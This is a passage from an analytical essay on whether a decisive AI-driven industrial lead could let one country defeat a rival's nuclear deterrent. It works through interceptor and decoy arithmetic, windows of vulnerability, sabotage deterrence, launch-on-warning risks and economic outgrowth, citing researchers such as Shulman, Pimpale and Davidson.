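| 10 | 300 | 3% | 8% |
| 20 | 600 | 0.003% | 5% |

Ten interceptors per warhead reduce the risk of a warhead getting through to about 3% if the interceptors fail independently. With a possible shared flaw, the risk never falls below 5%, however many interceptors the country builds, and if the flaw is real, all 30 warheads get through. Shulman's thousands of interceptors per missile would therefore be enough in number, but they wouldn't guarantee that the defence works.

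The number of surviving warheads could also be higher than 30. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that one submarine can carry as many as 200. If an attacker missed one fully loaded submarine, ten interceptors per warhead would leave an 18% chance that at least one warhead got through. Thirteen per warhead would bring the risk back below 3%, so a country with enough factories could prepare for this.

Decoys are harder to overcome just by building more interceptors. A light balloon follows the same path as a heavy warhead in space because there is no air to slow it. If each warhead travelled with nine convincing decoys, the defence in the illustration would need 3,000 interceptors instead of 300. Decoys are usually cheaper than interceptors, which favours the side firing the missiles. After a disarming strike, however, the rival could use only the decoys already on its surviving missiles, while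 the attacker could have spent years building interceptors. Pimpale also suggests hitting each object with a laser pulse, which would push a light decoy slightly off course but hardly move a warhead.

A country could partly make up for short warning time by putting more interceptors in orbit. An interceptor has to reach a missile while its engines are still burning, and a country with more interceptors is more likely to have one close enough. Most interceptors are over the wrong part of the Earth at any moment, so Pimpale's example uses 10,000 to stop one missile and 100,000 to stop ten from the same place. An attacker would also choose when the war began, so it could have its defences fully ready.

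He estimates that 100,000 orbiting interceptors might cost about $20 billion, half of it for launch. This assumes that launch prices fall from about $1,600 a kilogram to $100, and that AI and mass production cut the price of each interceptor to about $100,000. At present launch prices, and at the $0.9 million to $1.5 million per interceptor that he derives from a 1988 estimate, the total would be roughly $250 billion to $310 billion. Cheaper launches alone would not bring that down to $20 billion. Analysts quoted by Albon (2025), in *Golden Dome costs driven by interceptors, not launch, analysts say*, expected the interceptors to be the main expense. Cost is the kind of limit that the growth Shulman predicts would relax most directly.

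Even a perfect shield against missiles would leave other ways to deliver a weapon. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo for attacking coasts, and Winter-Levy noted that a government could smuggle weapons into enemy territory in advance. Pimpale thinks sonar and ordinary torpedoes could stop Poseidon, but neither those defenses nor missile interceptors would help against a bomb already inside the country.

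### Attack and defence together

Pimpale believes a large AI lead could make a disarming strike possible because the attacker could combine these methods without any one of them being perfect. In the illustration above, an attack that destroys 95% of the 600 warheads leaves 30. A defence that stops 90% of warheads would let through 60 of the original 600, but an average of only three of the remaining 30. Ten interceptors per warhead would reduce that average to 0.03. Pimpale thinks a defence against an intact Russian or Chinese arsenal is probably implausible even with advanced AI, but he considers a defence against a few dozen surviving missiles plausible.

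Pimpale's scenario takes place in the mid-2030s and does not require superintelligence. It assumes that AI can do most programming and routine office work, and that either the United States or China uses it to design weapons much faster and more cheaply than the other. He estimates that the leader would need two to five years to turn a sufficient AI lead into the ability to strike. The estimate depends on manufacturing, and he acknowledges that much of the knowledge needed to mass-produce complicated hardware is unwritten and that AI may not be able to automate it. Shulman's self-multiplying factories would remove that obstacle, but they are a much stronger assumption than Pimpale's.

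Multiplying the two success rates also makes the plan look safer than it is, because attack and defence can fail together. If the rival noticed the preparations, it would send its submarines to sea, move its trucks out of their garrisons and get ready to launch its silo missiles on warning. The defence might then face 300 warheads instead of 30. If it had a 90% chance of stopping each one, about 30 would get through.

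Pimpale acknowledges this problem. The most feasible version he describes is a surprise attack in peacetime, when most of the rival's weapons are in known places. But it depends on missile defence to stop any weapons that survive, and he doubts that a country could build a defence on that scale in secret, because construction would take three to five years and the rival could watch it.

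## Whether rivals would have time to respond, and whether the leader needs to attack

A rival that sees the leader building sensors and interceptors can respond with decoys, quieter submarines or more warheads, but these protect the rival only if they are ready before the leader can strike. The leader also might not need to strike, because Shulman described how a country could dominate a rival by outgrowing it.

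### Windows of vulnerability

Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that the danger depends on how quickly AI progress turns into military advantage and how quickly threatened governments adapt. If they adapt too slowly, there is a window of vulnerability in which one side can defeat the other's deterrent. Either very fast AI progress or a slow bureaucracy could cause this.

Suppose the leader needs three years to prepare a disarming strike. A rival that notices the preparations after one year and needs four more to adapt will be ready after five years, so it will be vulnerable for two years. If it needs only one year to adapt, it will be ready a year before the leader and won't be vulnerable to the strike.

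A rival would take longer to notice if the leader worked in secret. Winter-Levy pointed out that a government could, without any outward sign, get much better at analysing the intelligence it already collects, but others would see it filling the ocean with sensors or building a huge missile defence. A leader could still disguise the purpose of such construction, because a country undergoing an industrial expansion would be launching satellites and building factories anyway.

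Shulman expected AI to threaten nuclear deterrence when governments had the least time to think. He told 80,000 Hours that the threat would begin at about the point when AI could automate its own improvement, and that having two years rather than two months could then make an enormous difference. His remark about time concerned making AI safe, but a government trying to protect its nuclear forces would face the same shortage of time.

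Winter-Levy thought that even then the attacker would be slowed, because armed forces have to test new systems, rewrite their plans and rehearse an attack with thousands of steps. This usually takes much longer than a technical breakthrough. He also mentioned the researcher Edward Geist's argument that some of the technical problems may be too hard for any computer, but was not sure he would go that far. Institutional delay protects the rival only partly, because its own institutions are slow too.

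Lalwani said governments should take very fast AI progress seriously even if they think it unlikely. She and Winter-Levy recommended that governments hire people who understand AI, bring them together with nuclear experts, and search nuclear systems for weaknesses that AI could exploit. They also recommended that governments continue arms-control talks and be careful about describing AI as a wonder weapon, because that description could speed up nuclear competition.

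### How quickly a nuclear force can change

The United States began building its first Columbia-class missile submarine in 2020 and plans to finish it in 2031, according to Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*. They add that even modest changes to a warhead typically take a decade. If industry doubled once a year, which is slower than Shulman expected, it would grow about 2,000-fold (2^11) in those 11 years.

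That is a peacetime schedule for a new class of boat. Under more pressure, the United States started its Polaris programme in 1956 and sent its first ballistic-missile submarine on patrol in 1960. Even that schedule is longer than the lead of one or two years that Shulman had in mind. But a government can send more of its existing submarines to sea within weeks, and it may be able to put stored warheads back on missiles within months.

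Building a larger arsenal may also become a losing investment for the rival. Pimpale compares the two sides' costs. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, the rival can add missiles more cheaply than the leader can stop them. If AI cuts the price of an interceptor to $100,000 and the rival's costs stay the same, the leader gains the cost advantage. That advantage would disappear if the leader needed ten interceptors for each missile, since both sides would then spend $1 million per missile.

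Generous and colleagues doubt that modifying existing weapons would protect them against weaknesses that AI finds. They think preparing many different ways to retaliate would be safer, including designs that the United States developed but never deployed, so that no single breakthrough could defeat them all. They acknowledge that this could start a destabilizing arms race.

### What a deterrent buys

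*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* takes a position between Shulman's and Winter-Levy's. It argues that a nuclear deterrent gives a rival time. Uncertainty about a first strike makes the leader hesitate, and the rival uses the delay to strengthen its forces, which makes the leader hesitate again. But this works only if the rival can build or obtain advanced AI. Otherwise, its forces become obsolete while the leader's improve.

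The author therefore expects different outcomes for different countries. China would probably remain secure even if the United States reached AGI first, because it has its own AI industry and could automate its own factories. Russia has far more warheads than China but almost no ability to compete in AI, so its position would weaken unless a country such as China supplied it with computing power and models. Smaller nuclear powers would be the easiest to disarm, since they have fewer warheads and fewer kinds of launcher.

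The forecast for Russia is less certain than the one for China. Chinese companies publish models that anyone can download, so Russia would mainly need chips and factories. China would also have a strong reason to help, because if Russia were disarmed, China would face the United States alone.

### Sabotage before the lead becomes decisive

A government that expects to lose its deterrent has reason to act early. Hendrycks and colleagues expected rivals to sabotage any bid for dominance through AI, and they called the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction. The prospect of sabotage should discourage such bids.

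Oscar Delaney, a researcher at IAPS, broke the argument into three claims, using China as the country that falls behind. He thought it about 70% likely that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone developed superintelligence. If so, he gave a 60% chance that Chinese attacks would delay American AI development by at least six months. If both held, he gave a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that all three claims are true.

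Delaney considered attacks ranging from hacking a data centre to assassinating researchers, firing missiles, and exploding a nuclear weapon high above the United States to destroy electronics. He thought China was much less likely to choose the more extreme ones. AI progress is also gradual, so there may be no obvious moment to strike. China might instead prefer to catch up by copying American models. The United States could move its AI work into underground or dispersed data centres, although Delaney noted that most computing power is still easy to damage. Pimpale adds that sabotage works only early on, because a leader far enough ahead has already trained the systems it needs.

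A six-month delay would matter a great deal at the growth rates Shulman describes. If it cut a one-year industrial lead to six months, the leader's advantage would fall from 4,096:1 to 64:1 with monthly doubling, or from 4:1 to 2:1 with doubling every six months.

The second-strike objection also weakens the case for sabotage. If China is confident that its nuclear forces will survive, it has less reason to fear domination and so less reason to attack American data centres. Delaney lists the difficulty of overcoming nuclear deterrence as a reason to doubt that China would expect to lose its power.

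A treaty would be safer, but Pimpale doubts that a leading country would accept limits that benefit only the country behind. Delaney thought China might agree to restrain its own AI development in exchange, which would make a mutual slowdown easier for the United States to accept. Both points support Shulman's case for negotiating early, before either side knows who will lead.

### Faster launch decisions

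A government that doubts its ability to retaliate may also prepare to fire its weapons more quickly. It can launch on warning of an attack, or give officers authority to launch in advance (pre-delegation). Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, connects both practices to the fear that AI will make conventional war so fast that a country could lose before its leaders could decide what to do. He also expects governments with less confidence in their second strike to take more risks with AI in nuclear systems. Russia, North Korea and Pakistan may find automation more tempting than the United States does.

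In 1983 a Soviet warning system falsely showed an American nuclear attack. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly reported a malfunction. Horowitz worries that a future officer might trust an AI system over their own judgement, even though developers would have to train it mostly on simulated attacks.

Horowitz also gives reasons to expect caution. Armed forces want reliable weapons that they can control, and faster detection of a launch could give leaders more time to think. He thinks there is too little evidence to settle the question. Delegating launch authority in advance protects a deterrent against an attack on the country's leaders, but it also makes an accidental or unauthorized launch more likely. A deterrent could therefore survive advanced AI and still become more dangerous.

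### Outgrowing a rival without attacking it

Shulman told 80,000 Hours that a leader might have even fewer moral qualms about outgrowing its rival. An automated economy could keep growing by taking unclaimed natural resources. Most of Earth's sunlight falls on the oceans and Antarctica, and the oceans are largely international waters. There is far more energy in space. If other countries were about a year behind, the leader's self-copying machines might already be on the Moon and the asteroids by the time those countries caught up. The gap in industrial and military equipment could then last indefinitely, even though everyone had the same technology.

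The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids states to claim territory in space, but governments disagree about whether they may extract resources there and keep them.

The researcher Tom Davidson examined the economics in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). He considered growth that speeds up as an economy gets larger, because more output pays for more AI and robots. In his simple model, a country's output after time *t* is

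*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀/(1 − *kY*₀*t*),

where *Y*₀ is its starting output and *k* is a constant. Suppose one country starts twice as large as another. By the time it has grown tenfold, the smaller country has grown only about 1.8-fold, and the ratio between them has risen from 2 to 1 to 11 to 1. If both had doubled at the same steady rate, the ratio would not have changed.

Trade makes this harder for a single country. If the other countries traded freely among themselves and together produced more than the leader, they could grow faster than it, so the leader needs more than half of world output. The United States has about a quarter. Davidson thought AI might raise that to about 70% if it helped the United States as much as the Industrial Revolution helped Britain. He also noted that the United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

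Copying is a bigger obstacle. Most of the world's factories are outside the United States, so American AI companies could earn a great deal by helping manufacturers in countries such as Germany build robots, which would spread the technology. Davidson tentatively concluded that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a concerted effort to stop others from copying its technology. A country with 60% of world output might also get only 60% of the resources in space, though it could make a temporary lead permanent by taking that share while it was ahead.

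Davidson set aside whether other countries would intervene by force. A nuclear threat to stop expansion in space would be hard to believe. A government that threatened to destroy American cities unless the United States left the asteroids would be risking its own destruction over territory it had never owned. No single mine or solar farm would endanger that government's survival, although thousands eventually might. The government would also have to act early, because if the equipment doubled every month, there would be 64 times as much after six months.

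The rival would have options short of attacking cities. It could sabotage launch sites, shoot down spacecraft, or explode a nuclear weapon in orbit, which would damage satellites over a wide area, as an American test did in 1962. These threats are easier to believe than a threat to attack cities. They could work while the expansion still depended on launches from Earth, but would be much less effective once machines on the Moon could copy themselves. Shulman thought an attempt to remove the machines by force would fail because the leader would have so much more equipment.

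A rival with a secure second strike could still refuse demands, as North Korea does, even after the leader had outgrown it. But the time its deterrent provides is less valuable if the rival can't use that time to catch up. If the rival will always have a thousandth of the leader's resources, the leader can keep adding sensors and interceptors for as long as they improve its chances against the deterrent.

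### Gradual demands

A leader could also use its strength to extract one concession after another. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* gives the example of the United States building overwhelming conventional forces to secure Taiwan's independence, while using propaganda to persuade the Chinese elite that a war would be unwinnable. The United States could also carry out hard-to-trace attacks on Chinese industry. The paper compares this to the American arms race with the Soviet Union, whose cost contributed to the Soviet collapse.

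The Soviet collapse is good evidence that nuclear weapons cannot save a government from internal failure. The Soviet government had tens of thousands of warheads and lost its empire without using one. Russia kept the arsenal, though, so the collapse did not leave it defenceless.

A leader making gradual demands would also have trouble knowing when to stop. The essay's author noted that a decision to escalate can depend on domestic politics or personal honour, so a government might tolerate a serious loss and then react violently to a minor one. Even if each demand carried only an independent 1% chance of nuclear war, 20 demands would carry a chance of about 18%. Advanced AI might help the leader predict or manipulate a rival's decisions, but the author expected the rival's own AI advisers to protect it from the worst manipulation. Winter-Levy described the record of using sanctions, cyberattacks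 and propaganda to coerce nuclear-armed states as "extremely mixed, to put it very generously".

### The size of the lead in late 2026

No country has the one- or two-year lead in automated industry that Shulman's scenario requires. American companies have the strongest AI models, and the best Chinese models trail them by months. This software lead becomes an industrial lead only if AI can run factories that build more factories, and if the machines multiply before China catches up.

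The American and Chinese economies still grow by a few per cent a year, so each takes well over a decade to double. China is also ahead in some of the industries that would have to expand. In 2024 Chinese factories installed more than half of the world's new industrial robots, while American factories installed less than a tenth. If AI suddenly made robots far more useful, China would start with many more of them, so the country that led in AI might not gain the industrial lead.

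Forecasts of how fast AI could change the economy differ enormously. RAND modelled a world in which AI can completely replace human workers, and found that annual growth averaged 3.8 percentage points more than in a world where AI only assists people. If growth would otherwise be 2%, it would rise to 5.8%. The economy would then double in about 12 years, and a one-year lead would make a country only about 6% larger than a rival that started at the same size. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* describes feedback loops that could speed up change much more, but suggests that those outside AI software may take five to 20 years rather than a few months.

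Davidson estimated that physical capital would double in about a year after AGI, and later added that a burst of AI self-improvement could make faster doubling more plausible. At one doubling a year, a six-month industrial lead would give the leader about 1.4 times as much physical capital as its rival. That is a much smaller gap than the one between the American and Russian economies today.
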